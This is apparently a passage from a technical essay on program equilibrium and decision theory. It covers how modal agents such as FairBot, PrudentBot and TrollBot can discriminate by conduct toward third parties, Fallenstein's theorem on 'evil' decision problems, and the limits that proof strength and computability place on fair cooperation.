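CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and both earn 2. DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they defect in return. Arbital leaves TrollBot's match against its own copy as an exercise. DefectBot does not cooperate with itself, so TrollBot defects against it. Two TrollBots therefore defect against each other.

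Arbital uses TrollBot to show that no unexploitable program can get cooperation from every opponent that cooperates with at least one program. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and any program that cooperates with DefectBot is exploitable by definition.

A test of conduct toward a third party can also be harmless. JustBot bases its move only on whether its opponent provably cooperates with FairBot, yet it acts exactly as FairBot would in every match. Barasz and colleagues nevertheless count such imitators as another obstacle to defining an optimal modal agent. An agent would get the highest payoff by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, but no modal agent can treat the two differently.

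The choice of third party affects which opponents can exploit a program. In the comments on the online post *Is there only one FairBot?*, one reader assumed from the name that JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with CooperateBot. TrollBot does, so this version would cooperate with TrollBot. But this version defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot would defect against it and earn 3, leaving it with −1. The standard JustBot avoids this loss because it tests opponents against FairBot, and TrollBot defects against FairBot.

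### Two safe programs that defect against each other

TrollBot and the agent that favours DefectBot are poor strategies, so it may seem that only badly designed programs discriminate this way. The following program, K, is a counterexample. It combines FairBot's test with the test that the reader attributed to JustBot:

K(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(K) = C] and PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = C].

K cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate both with K and with CooperateBot. Its first condition makes it unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. The outcomes of its matches follow from the two conditions:

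1. *CooperateBot.* CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it passes both tests. PA can verify this, so PA proves that K cooperates with CooperateBot.
2. *K's own copy.* By the first match, K provably passes its own second test. K therefore cooperates with its copy if and only if PA proves that it does. Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation.
3. *FairBot.* FairBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so only the first test remains. K cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that K does. This is the same circle as between two FairBots, so both cooperate.
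4. *DefectBot.* DefectBot fails both tests, so K defects. PA+1 can prove this, just as it can for FairBot.
5. *PrudentBot.* PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PA therefore has no proof that it cooperates there, and K defects. PrudentBot then has no proof that K cooperates with it, so it defects too.

K and PrudentBot are thus both unexploitable, and each cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot. When they play each other, each gets 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

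The fourth match shows that K passes PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against K only because K does not cooperate with it, while K defects because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Removing the second test from either program would turn that program into FairBot, and the two would then cooperate.

Both programs fail the ban on naming particular programs, but they satisfy every other condition considered so far that FairBot satisfies. Each reads the other's text only to reason about its actions. Both are modal agents of rank 1, and each names a single constant program as its third party. A milder rule that allowed only CooperateBot and DefectBot as third parties would therefore admit both programs, and the conflict would remain.

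### A standard or a badge of membership

One can read K's second test as a principle of not cooperating with programs that exploit the defenceless. K would then resemble a person who won't do business with a firm that cheats its trusting customers, even if the firm would deal honestly with that person. One can also read the test as a check for membership in a group, namely the programs that don't exploit CooperateBot. Payoffs help to decide between these readings but don't settle the question.

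Consider a population of FairBots, PrudentBots, CooperateBots and Ks in which everyone meets opponents at random. Let k, p and c be the shares of K, PrudentBot and CooperateBot. The average payoffs are:

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 |
| K | 2 − 2p |
| PrudentBot | 2 − 2k + c |
| CooperateBot | 2 − 3p |

K never earns more than FairBot in this population, and it earns less if there are any PrudentBots. Its second test adds no protection, because the first already makes it unexploitable. PrudentBot's second test earns it an extra unit from each CooperateBot. A purely self-interested author therefore has some reason to write PrudentBot, but no reason within these matches to write K instead of FairBot.

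However, K changes the incentives of other authors. PrudentBot earns more than FairBot only if c is greater than 2k. If CooperateBots make up 20% of the population, PrudentBot loses its advantage once Ks reach 10%. Authors who expect many Ks would do better to submit FairBot, and CooperateBots would then earn 2 instead of −1 in matches that would otherwise have been against PrudentBots. This effect supports the first reading, since K gives up some of its own payoff in a way that protects a third party.

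Barasz and colleagues think that CooperateBot does not deserve protection. Besides the cold virus, their announcement of the paper mentions rocks, and says that a program should not make concessions to them merely because they have not fallen on it. They add that if a player cared enough about the other's welfare to prefer mutual cooperation, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. K's author could accept this and still object to PrudentBot, because PrudentBot harms CooperateBot in matches in which K does not play, and the payoffs in K's own match with PrudentBot do not include that harm.

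The online post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* sides with Barasz and colleagues on this point. It describes as troubling that one of its own rules seemed to test how the opponent would treat CooperateBot, because a program shouldn't care whether its opponent exploits CooperateBot. But a commenter on the post called PrudentBot's choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" too. The commenter argued that PrudentBot needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, and that conduct toward DefectBot is only a stand-in for this.

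This suggests a criterion to distinguish the two tests. PrudentBot's test gives evidence about its own match, since an opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot will probably cooperate whatever PrudentBot does. K's test adds nothing to what K has already established about its own safety. However, the criterion depends on why the author included the test, which the formula does not show. Someone who wants K to enforce a norm would write the same program as someone who wants it to recognise fellow members. And if authors began to use how a program treats CooperateBot as a sign of membership, the sign would work equally well even if no one still cared about CooperateBot.

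### Judging only conduct toward oneself

A stricter fix is to ban third parties and allow only modal agents of rank 0. As written, TrollBot, PrudentBot and K all break this rule.

No rewriting of K could comply with it. Suppose a rank-0 program X has the formula φ and, like K, provably defects against DefectBot in PA+1. FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Since X passes PrudentBot's second test, PrudentBot cooperates with X under the corresponding condition. If A stands for X's cooperation, both matches have the same equation:

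A ↔ φ(□A).

An equation of this form has only one solution, so X must take the same action against FairBot and PrudentBot. K takes different actions against them, so K has no equivalent of rank 0.

The ban also removes PrudentBot's main advantage. Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues states that if PA proves that a rank-0 modal agent X cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof is short:

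1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X cooperates with it if and only if φ(⊤) holds.
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By assumption PA has such a proof, and PA can verify this. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. The input to φ is thus provably equivalent to ⊤ in both matches, so X provably takes the same action against FairBot as against CooperateBot. That action is cooperation.

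The word "provably" barely weakens the result, because FairBot defects against X if PA has no proof that X cooperates with FairBot. So no rank-0 program can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues called this surprising, because they had found it clunky to define modal agents by reference to simpler ones and had wondered whether they could avoid doing so.

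In a population without K, an author who would otherwise submit PrudentBot loses an average of c per match under the ban. If CooperateBots make up 20% of the population, FairBot averages 2 per match and PrudentBot averages 2.2. Anyone who thinks exploiting CooperateBot is wrong may not consider this a loss.

Commenters on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tried to avoid the trade-off by making a program's choice depend on what its opponent would do if the program defected. One proposed SharkBot, which adds such a condition to FairBot's rule, and was fairly sure that it would cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. But SharkBot's rule mentions only the two players' actions toward each other, so if it is also a formula of provability logic with every variable inside a □, it has rank 0, and by Theorem 4.10 it cannot do both.

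The post's author proposed another version, which cooperates if PA proves two statements: (1) if the program provably cooperates, the opponent cooperates, and (2) if the program provably defects, the opponent defects. Against FairBot, the first statement is trivial. The second amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, because it requires that PA not prove both that the program cooperates and that it defects. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the program defects against FairBot. The author later recognised that having to assume consistency seemed fatal to the proposal.

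The online post *yet more modal combat* proposes a program that uses a weak and a strong proof system and refers only to its own match. According to the post, the program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with some versions of FairBot. If a rank-0 formula can express the program, the standard FairBot cannot be one of those versions.

The ban leaves few useful programs. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* classifies the rank-0 formulas without nested □s. Such a formula can depend only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that the opponent defects, and whether PA is inconsistent. Among these formulas, only FairBot's makes a program both unexploitable and able to cooperate with its own copy. Formulas with nested □s add programs that differ from FairBot in how strong a proof others need about them.

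### Prejudice passed on by reciprocity

A program that judges opponents only by their conduct toward itself can still end up treating them according to identity, if the opponents do so first. Let Y be the opponent from the earlier example that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot₁. Y defects against FairBot₂, which is FairBot₁ with an added comment. Y and FairBot₁ earn 2 each, while Y and FairBot₂ earn 0 each. FairBot₂'s own rule does not discriminate by identity, but FairBot₂ defects against Y because Y treats the two files differently.

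FairBot₂ could avoid this only by cooperating with Y for a payoff of −1. The same holds for any unexploitable program, since such a program must defect whenever its opponent does. So whenever another program defects against it because of its identity, its own record also shows a defection. Any condition on programs that prevents this also excludes every unexploitable program.

Third-party tests can then spread the prejudice to other matches. Let T cooperate with V if and only if PA proves that V cooperates with Y. T cooperates with FairBot₁ and defects against FairBot₂, so it reproduces Y's distinction between the two texts without comparing texts itself. T is still behavioural, because its action depends only on its opponent's conduct toward Y, and the two FairBots are not behaviourally equivalent.

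The definition of modal agents excludes T because T's third party, Y, is not a modal agent, but it does not stop prejudices based on conduct from spreading in the same way. Suppose program M cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates both with M and with K. M never mentions CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with K, so it passes M's second test, and M and FairBot cooperate by the usual circle. PrudentBot defects against K, so it fails the test and M defects against it. But PrudentBot would have cooperated with K if K had provably cooperated with it. M therefore penalises PrudentBot for responding to K's defection, and PrudentBot defects against M in return. An author could then write another program that tests conduct toward M, and so on up the ranks.

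A ban on third parties would stop this spread, because a rank-0 program has no access to what happened in other matches. Y's prejudice would then affect only Y's own matches, where FairBot₂ would still earn 0 because of a comment.

### Whether such programs would arise

Barasz and colleagues accept that modal agents can reward and punish in these ways, but do not expect to encounter a TrollBot or a JustBot "arising naturally". They expect the common programs to be those that ignore predictions about others, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and those that use them meaningfully, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Among these, they consider PrudentBot good enough. They say similarly in their announcement that nobody trying to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma would write a program that favours CooperateBot over PrudentBot.

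The payoffs support this reply in TrollBot's case. TrollBot earns 2 against CooperateBot and 0 against DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and another TrollBot. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other four. An author with no interest in other programs' results would do at least as well with DefectBot in each of these matches, and DefectBot is simpler to write.

The reply is weaker if a program's author has an interest in other programs' results. Someone who benefits from DefectBot's success may have a reason to submit TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with DefectBot. Tournaments can create such interests. In the Manifold contest, an entrant could have used two programs to help a third by rewarding opponents for cooperating with the third.

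The reply also does not cover K, which is neither exploitable nor absurd. In a population without PrudentBots, K earns as much as FairBot, so an author who cares even slightly about how others treat CooperateBot loses nothing by submitting K. K also needs no elaborate construction, since it differs from PrudentBot mainly in which constant program it uses for its second test. If PrudentBot counts as natural, it is hard to explain why K should not.

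Barasz and colleagues wondered whether their reasoning about natural programs could be formalized elegantly. One option is to specify how likely each kind of opponent is and compare average payoffs. This would count heavily against TrollBot on almost any assumptions, but the verdict on K would depend on the share of PrudentBots, and the verdict on PrudentBot on whether CooperateBots outnumber Ks by more than two to one.

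## The same gap in definitions of a fair decision problem

Decision theorists compare decision rules by the payoffs that agents get from following them. This comparison means little if the test problem penalises agents for using a particular rule, so they needed a definition of a fair problem. The usual definition is that a problem is fair if payoffs depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. This definition has the same weakness as the requirement that programs treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike.

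### Payoffs that depend only on actions

The definition grew out of a dispute about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take box B alone or both A and B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks actions by what they cause, recommends taking both boxes because their contents can no longer change. Agents who follow this advice usually get $1,000, and agents who take only B usually get $1,000,000.

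Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that some problems do this. Their example is a predictor that rewards agents for following the rule "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes everyone else. They call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes a decision procedure. They don't consider Newcomb's problem unfair, because its predictor responds only to the predicted action. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* defines a fair class of problems as one where payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms.

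A plainly unfair variant of Newcomb's problem penalizes agents that run timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. In the variant, box B is empty for TDT agents and contains $1,000,000 for everyone else. An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 if it runs TDT and $1,001,000 if it doesn't. The definition excludes this problem because two agents make the same choice and get different payoffs.

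### A predictor that simulates someone else

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone found a way to target TDT without breaking the definition. The predictor announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only B, and nothing if it took both. Box A contains $1,000 as before.

| | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent took only B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
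| Simulated agent took both | $0 | $1,000 |

The simulation is over before anyone chooses, so every agent faces the same row. But a TDT agent's choice always matches the simulated one, so it can reach only the top-left and bottom-right cells. It takes only B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took only B, and it takes both boxes for $1,001,000. The gap grows with the amount in box A. If A holds $900,000, the TDT agent still gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent gets $1,900,000.

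Payoffs in this problem depend only on actions, but equal payoffs for equal actions do not give agents equal opportunities. A TDT agent that took both boxes after its simulated counterpart took one would also get the larger sum, but no such agent can exist.

A TDT agent can be put at a disadvantage even if it randomises. In drnickbone's second problem there are ten boxes, and the agent may take one. The predictor estimates how often a TDT agent would take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The least likely box has a probability of at most 10%, so a TDT agent can expect at most $100,000. It achieves this by choosing uniformly, and the money is then in box 1. Any other agent that can follow this reasoning takes box 1 and gets $1,000,000. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's expected payoff falls to $10,000.

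### Fallenstein's theorem

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the modal agents paper, turned the argument into a theorem of provability logic. Sentences represent the agent's possible actions, and exactly one of them is true. The possible outcomes are represented the same way and ranked from best to worst. A *decision problem* P(a) gives the outcome for an agent whose action is a. A *decision theory* T(u) gives an action for an agent in a world whose outcome is u.

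The problem can run the agent, as a predictor does, but the agent can only reason about what can be proved about the world. The variable u may therefore appear in T only inside a □, as in the formula of a modal agent.

Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if the logic of provability proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

meaning that if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. The theorem concerns any such decision theory T with at least two available actions and two outcome levels. It states that some provably extensional problem gives T only the second-best outcome and gives another decision theory the best one. Fallenstein calls these problems "evil". The construction has five steps:

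1. *Define a comparison.* Let F(a, b) give the best outcome if the actions a and b differ, and the second-best if they are the same.
2. *Find the target's action.* Let B be the action that T takes when F compares it with itself, so that B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The theorem that settled matches between modal agents guarantees a solution, because u stands inside a □ in T.
3. *Define the problem.* Let P(a) = F(a, B). B is now a fixed sentence that does not depend on who faces the problem. Since a appears only outside □, extensionality follows by ordinary propositional logic.
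4. *Let the target face it.* T's action on P has to satisfy the same equation as B, because P(B) is F(B, B). The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, so T does B and gets the second-best outcome.
5. *Find a rival.* B is one definite action. The theory "always take action i", for any i other than B, gets the best outcome.

The theorem proves only that each decision theory fails on some problem. No single problem makes them all fail, and the theory that succeeds may be as crude as "always take action 2". The theorem also does not establish how common evil problems are. It only ranks outcomes, so the loss may be a dollar or a million. It covers deterministic agents that reason by proof, while drnickbone's ten boxes make the corresponding informal case against agents that randomise.

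*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT). It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searches for a PA proof that some action leads to the outcome, and takes the first action for which it finds one. In the evil problem built against it, PA proves that UDT's action will match B, so UDT can prove that it will get the second-best outcome. It finds no proof that any action leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 1 and does worse than an agent that always takes action 2.

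### A reciprocal program aimed at FairBot

The same construction works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The following example does not come from the cited works. Let E be a program that cooperates with an opponent V if and only if V's action against E differs from FairBot's action against E.

When E meets FairBot, it compares FairBot's action with itself, finds no difference and defects. PA proves this from E's code, so FairBot finds no proof that E cooperates and defects too. Since FairBot defects, another opponent's action differs from FairBot's exactly when that opponent cooperates. E therefore cooperates with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it.

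MirrorBot copies its opponent's action, so its response depends only on that action. But FairBot cooperates with MirrorBot, by the same proof as with the ε-grounded FairBot. The table gives each program's payoff, which equals its opponent's in these matches.

| Opponent | MirrorBot | E |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot searching for proofs in PA+1 | 2 | 2 |

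E meets a stricter standard than the behavioural condition because it responds only to an opponent's action in the current match, as perfect reciprocity would require. FairBot still does worse against E than CooperateBot does. Unlike TrollBot and the programs from the separation result, E does not need an opponent's conduct in another match to pick out a target.

FairBot fails the strict standard, extensionality. The behavioural condition requires equal treatment only when PA proves that two opponents act alike. Extensionality requires PA to prove that *if* they act alike, they get equal treatment, even when PA cannot prove that they do act alike. CooperateBot and the agent that cooperates only if PA is consistent both cooperate, yet FairBot treats them differently. A definition of fairness that excludes FairBot but admits a program built to frustrate it is a poor test for discrimination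 by identity.

Two things change when the judge is a player. First, discrimination can lower the judge's own payoff. A predictor loses nothing by leaving a box empty, but E gets 0 from FairBot where MirrorBot gets 2. In the matches above, an author who cares only about payoffs has no reason to prefer E. But payoffs do not always discourage discriminating programs, as the case of K showed.

A player can also gain from being predictable. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives their own number in dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person reasons that the agent will predict any choice and adapt to it, so the person writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The payoffs depend only on the numbers, but the better predictor gets $1 and the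 other player gets $9.

The second change is that neither player has a privileged position. Newcomb's predictor can run the agent because the agent does not run the predictor. E needs the same asymmetry because it must know its opponent's actual move. This works against modal agents, but two copies of E would each wait for the other. If both programs reason by proof instead, every match has an outcome, but the judge's response depends on what PA can prove about an action and is no longer extensional in general.

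### Narrower definitions and other replies

An obvious repair is to forbid a problem to refer to any agent except the one facing it. This would exclude drnickbone's predictor, since it simulates a TDT agent whoever is choosing. It would also exclude many ordinary problems, such as a trader's decision that depends on forecasts of what other traders will do. And it does not remove the targeting, because the reference can disappear from the description. FairBot cooperates with E only if PA is inconsistent, so E's rule is equivalent to this one:

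Cooperate if exactly one of these is true: the opponent cooperates with me; PA is inconsistent.

The rewritten rule doesn't mention any program, but it still works against FairBot. The problem built against UDT can likewise be rewritten as a choice between two actions whose payoffs depend on a sentence about the consistency of arithmetic. Someone reading that description might not realize which decision theory the problem was meant to defeat.

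Another reply is that the target is no less rational than its rival but lacks information. To beat a TDT agent, a CDT agent has to work out what the TDT agent did, which takes more reasoning than the TDT agent used. One participant in the later discussion suggested that the comparison would be fair if the target first learned its rival's decision, but then withdrew the suggestion because the predictor can simulate a target that has received the same hint. In the two-box problem, a TDT agent that learns that CDT agents take both boxes still makes the same choice as a simulated agent that has learned this too, so it would get $1,000 if it took both.

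In reply, Fallenstein gives up on a single best theory and asks whether the target could succeed with better axioms. In a provably extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome, even if PA can't prove which. If UDT searches for proofs in PA plus a true statement of these outcomes, it finds the best action and takes it. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, in which UDT does at least as well as any given rival if UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and gets. A comment there adds that a strong enough consistency axiom is sufficient, so each problem doesn't need its own axioms.

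Both examples above fit this result. With two actions, PA+2 proves that the original UDT takes action 1 on its evil problem, so a UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. Similarly, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 achieves mutual cooperation with E. But each strengthened program has an evil problem of its own. Replacing FairBot with its PA+1 version in E's definition gives a new program that defects against the PA+1 version and cooperates with a FairBot that searches in PA+2. The result shows that the target's failure can be fixed in each case, but it does not give a definition of fairness under which a single program is never at a disadvantage.

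One commenter proposed that TDT agents protect themselves by becoming different from one another. Suppose each has a random bit in its source code, and in the ten-box problem agents with one value always take box 1 while the others always take box 2. If the predictor simulates the first kind, it puts the money in box 2, and if it simulates the second kind, it puts the money in box 1. An agent wins whenever the simulated agent was of the other kind, so if both kinds are equally likely to be simulated, it expects $500,000 instead of $100,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, TDT agents cooperate with their copies because their choices are linked, and variants that can prove theirs are not linked lose this reason to cooperate. A participant in the discussion warned that the variants might become CliqueBots, each cooperating only with its exact clones. There would also still be an evil problem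 designed against each variant.

The definition that Yudkowsky and Soares defend is wider than extensionality in one respect, since it also allows payoffs to depend on predictions of the agent's action. This has the advantage of admitting judges like FairBot, which respond to what they can prove. However, it loses Fallenstein's positive result, as a pair of very simple problems shows. The first pays $1,000,000 if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second pays $1,000,000 if PA proves that it takes action 2. Neither mentions any decision theory, and an agent that always takes the right action for one of them wins that one. Yet no decision theory of Fallenstein's kind wins both:

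1. If PA were inconsistent, every statement of the form □P would be true. The theory's action depends only on such statements, so it would take the same action in both problems. PA can prove this conditional.
2. To win both, the theory would have to provably take action 1 in the first problem and action 2 in the second.
3. PA would then prove that the two actions differ, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can't do so if it is consistent.

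Strengthening the agent's axioms does not help here, because the predictor still searches in PA.

Some participants in these discussions doubted that fairness was worth defining. They preferred to look for the decision theory that does best on the problems agents are likely to face. On that approach, drnickbone's predictor matters only in proportion to how often agents are likely to face it. But this approach cannot identify discrimination, because a rare predictor that targets one decision theory would barely change that theory's average performance.

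## Limits set by proof strength and computation

Some programs treat opponents unequally even though their programmers did not intend it. A program can act only on what it can prove or compute about its opponent, and two opponents that behave the same way may differ in how hard their behaviour is to prove. Rewriting the program's rule often moves this discrimination elsewhere instead of removing it.

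### A FairBot with a second layer of proof

A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that has no standard name and is called DoubleFairBot here. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, while DoubleFairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that such a proof exists. With p again standing for "the opponent cooperates with me", FairBot's formula is □p and DoubleFairBot's is □□p. Both programs have rank 0.

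DoubleFairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true statements. If DoubleFairBot cooperates, PA proves □p, so □p is true. PA therefore proves p, so p is also true.

DoubleFairBot also cooperates with its own copy. Let A and B stand for the cooperation of the two copies, so that A ↔ □□B and B ↔ □□A. If PA proves A ∧ B, then PA also proves that it does, so □□A and □□B hold and both copies cooperate. This argument can be formalized in PA, which gives PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and PA therefore proves A ∧ B by Löb's theorem. DoubleFairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

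PrudentBot nevertheless treats the two differently. Its second test requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

1. *FairBot.* As before, its action against DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥. The extra axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects.
2. *DoubleFairBot.* Its action against DefectBot is equivalent to □□⊥. PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+1 itself. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot do so if it is consistent.
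3. *The match.* DoubleFairBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects. PA then has no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and DoubleFairBot defects too.

Each gets 0, whereas PrudentBot and FairBot get 2 each. DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot, just as FairBot does, and fails only because the proof needs one more axiom.

One participant in the discussion defended PrudentBot's verdict as reasonable caution, arguing that if a system cannot prove that a program defects against DefectBot, it cannot prove that the program is unexploitable either. But FairBot fails that standard too. To prove that an opponent that cooperates only if PA+1 is inconsistent never exploits FairBot, PA+1 would have to prove □□□⊥ → □□⊥, which it cannot. PrudentBot accepts FairBot because it checks only one match, for which PA+1 happens to be strong enough.

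The same calculation covers other versions of FairBot:

| Program | Cooperates with DefectBot only if | Weakest PA+n that proves it defects |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | PA is inconsistent | PA+1 |
| DoubleFairBot | PA+1 is inconsistent | PA+2 |
| FairBot searching in PA+1 | PA+1 is inconsistent | PA+2 |
| FairBot with k boxes | PA+(k−1) is inconsistent | PA+k |

The third row shows a problem with PrudentBot. If an author gives FairBot a stronger proof system so that it can recognise more cooperators, PrudentBot no longer cooperates with FairBot.

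Barasz and colleagues suggest running PrudentBot's second test in a much higher PA+n, so that it can cooperate with more programs. The first test still guarantees that PrudentBot is unexploitable, and CooperateBot still fails the second because no sound system proves that it defects. With the second test in PA+2, PrudentBot cooperates with DoubleFairBot. But there is always a cutoff, since a test in PA+n admits the FairBot with k boxes only if k is at most n. Even the union of all these systems, PA+ω, cannot prove that a FairBot searching in PA+ω defects against DefectBot.

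### WaitFairBot

A second family of programs defeats every cutoff in a different way. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot_K, which cooperates with X if and only if

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K) = C]),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. In words, PA+K must be consistent, and it must prove that X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. Assuming that PA+K is consistent, the first condition is true and changes nothing in practice. But a proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with anyone has to include a proof that PA+K is consistent, which takes PA+(K+1). A FairBot that searches in PA+m therefore cooperates with WaitFairBot_K only if m is greater than K.

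Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They sketch a proof using Kripke frames, a kind of model for provability logic. The following version of the proof uses only proof systems.

Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. The argument behind the separation result shows that PA+n proves this defection for some n. For any K ≥ n, let PA* be PA+K plus the false axiom that PA+K is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA* is consistent if PA+K is.

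1. The false axiom is □ᴷ⁺¹⊥, so PA* proves that PA proves □ᴷ⊥, and therefore that PA proves PA+K inconsistent. An inconsistent PA+K would make WaitFairBot_K defect against everyone. PA* thus proves that PA proves WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot to act alike.
2. X's action depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions. PA* therefore proves that X treats WaitFairBot_K as it treats DefectBot, and so defects.
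3. PA* contains all the axioms of PA+K. If PA+K proved that X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K, PA* would prove a contradiction. PA+K therefore has no such proof, and WaitFairBot_K defects.

CooperateBot avoids this problem. PA proves that it cooperates, so WaitFairBot_K cooperates too and both get 2. Thus, for every modal agent that protects itself against DefectBot, there is a WaitFairBot with which CooperateBot does better than that agent. This is hard to count as a flaw in the modal agents, because WaitFairBot_K also defects against its own copy, whose cooperation PA+K cannot prove. DoubleFairBot raises a more serious fairness problem, since it cooperates with its copy and with FairBot and still loses a partner.

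### Rice's theorem

The programs discussed so far could search through infinitely many proofs. Programs that must halt face a stricter limit, which follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes and not on its text, such as returning C on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

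Suppose a program P halts on every input and treats two opponents alike whenever they give the same output on every input. Whether P cooperates with Y then depends only on what Y computes, and can be decided by running P on Y. By Rice's theorem, a decidable property of this kind holds for all programs or for none, so P either always cooperates, like CooperateBot, or always defects, like DefectBot. The self-referential program used earlier against text tests proves a slightly stronger result, that P must be constant even if it only has to treat opponents alike when PA proves them equivalent.

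A program that always halts cannot be both behavioural and non-constant. The idealised FairBot is both, so it is not computable, and no program that always halts can match its action against every opponent. An endless search would find any proof of cooperation, but if none existed it would never stop, and that is the case in which FairBot has to defect. The ε-grounded FairBot can be both behavioural and non-constant because it does not always halt.

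Rice's theorem assumes that any text at all may turn up as an opponent. Restricting the admissible opponents changes the result:

- *A finite list.* A program can store a table with an action for each listed opponent and give functionally identical ones the same entry. It always halts on the list, but its author has to do all the reasoning in advance.
- *Programs that are sure to halt.* TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and returns the same action. It halts whenever that simulated match does, gives functionally identical opponents the same treatment, and is not constant.
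- *Modal agents submitted as formulas.* An algorithm can compute any match between them, so it can compute FairBot's action against each one.

TitForTatBot's simplicity makes it exploitable. OBot, from the same collection, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot. OBot gets 3 and TitForTatBot gets −1.

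No algorithm can recognise exactly the programs that always halt, so an organiser who wants to guarantee that every entrant halts must turn away some programs that would have halted, perhaps because nobody could prove that they would. Even before any match begins, the organiser therefore treats those programs worse because they are hard to analyse.

### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

Another way to make FairBot halt is to limit its search to proofs of at most k symbols, as in DUPOC(k). The notation □ₖP means that P has such a proof. Ordinary Löb's theorem does not bound the length of proofs, so proving that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate requires a bounded version of it.

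Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved this version. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. In the form needed here, the theorem says:

If the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some threshold, then it proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but also counts the symbols in each proof. It uses a second limit, g(k), that is far smaller than k but far larger than the number of digits in k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).

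1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can verify that proof and combine the result with ψ(k) to prove p(k). This makes the proof longer, but for large k it still fits within k symbols, so □ₖp(k) holds.
2. By assumption, □ₖp(k) implies p(k). A short proof of ψ(k) would therefore make p(k) true. That is what ψ(k) asserts, so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
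3. To apply this general proof to a particular k, one only has to write k into it. Its length is then a constant plus a small multiple of the number of digits in k, which is less than g(k) once k is large. So ψ(k) does have a short proof, and p(k) follows.

For two copies of DUPOC(k), let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

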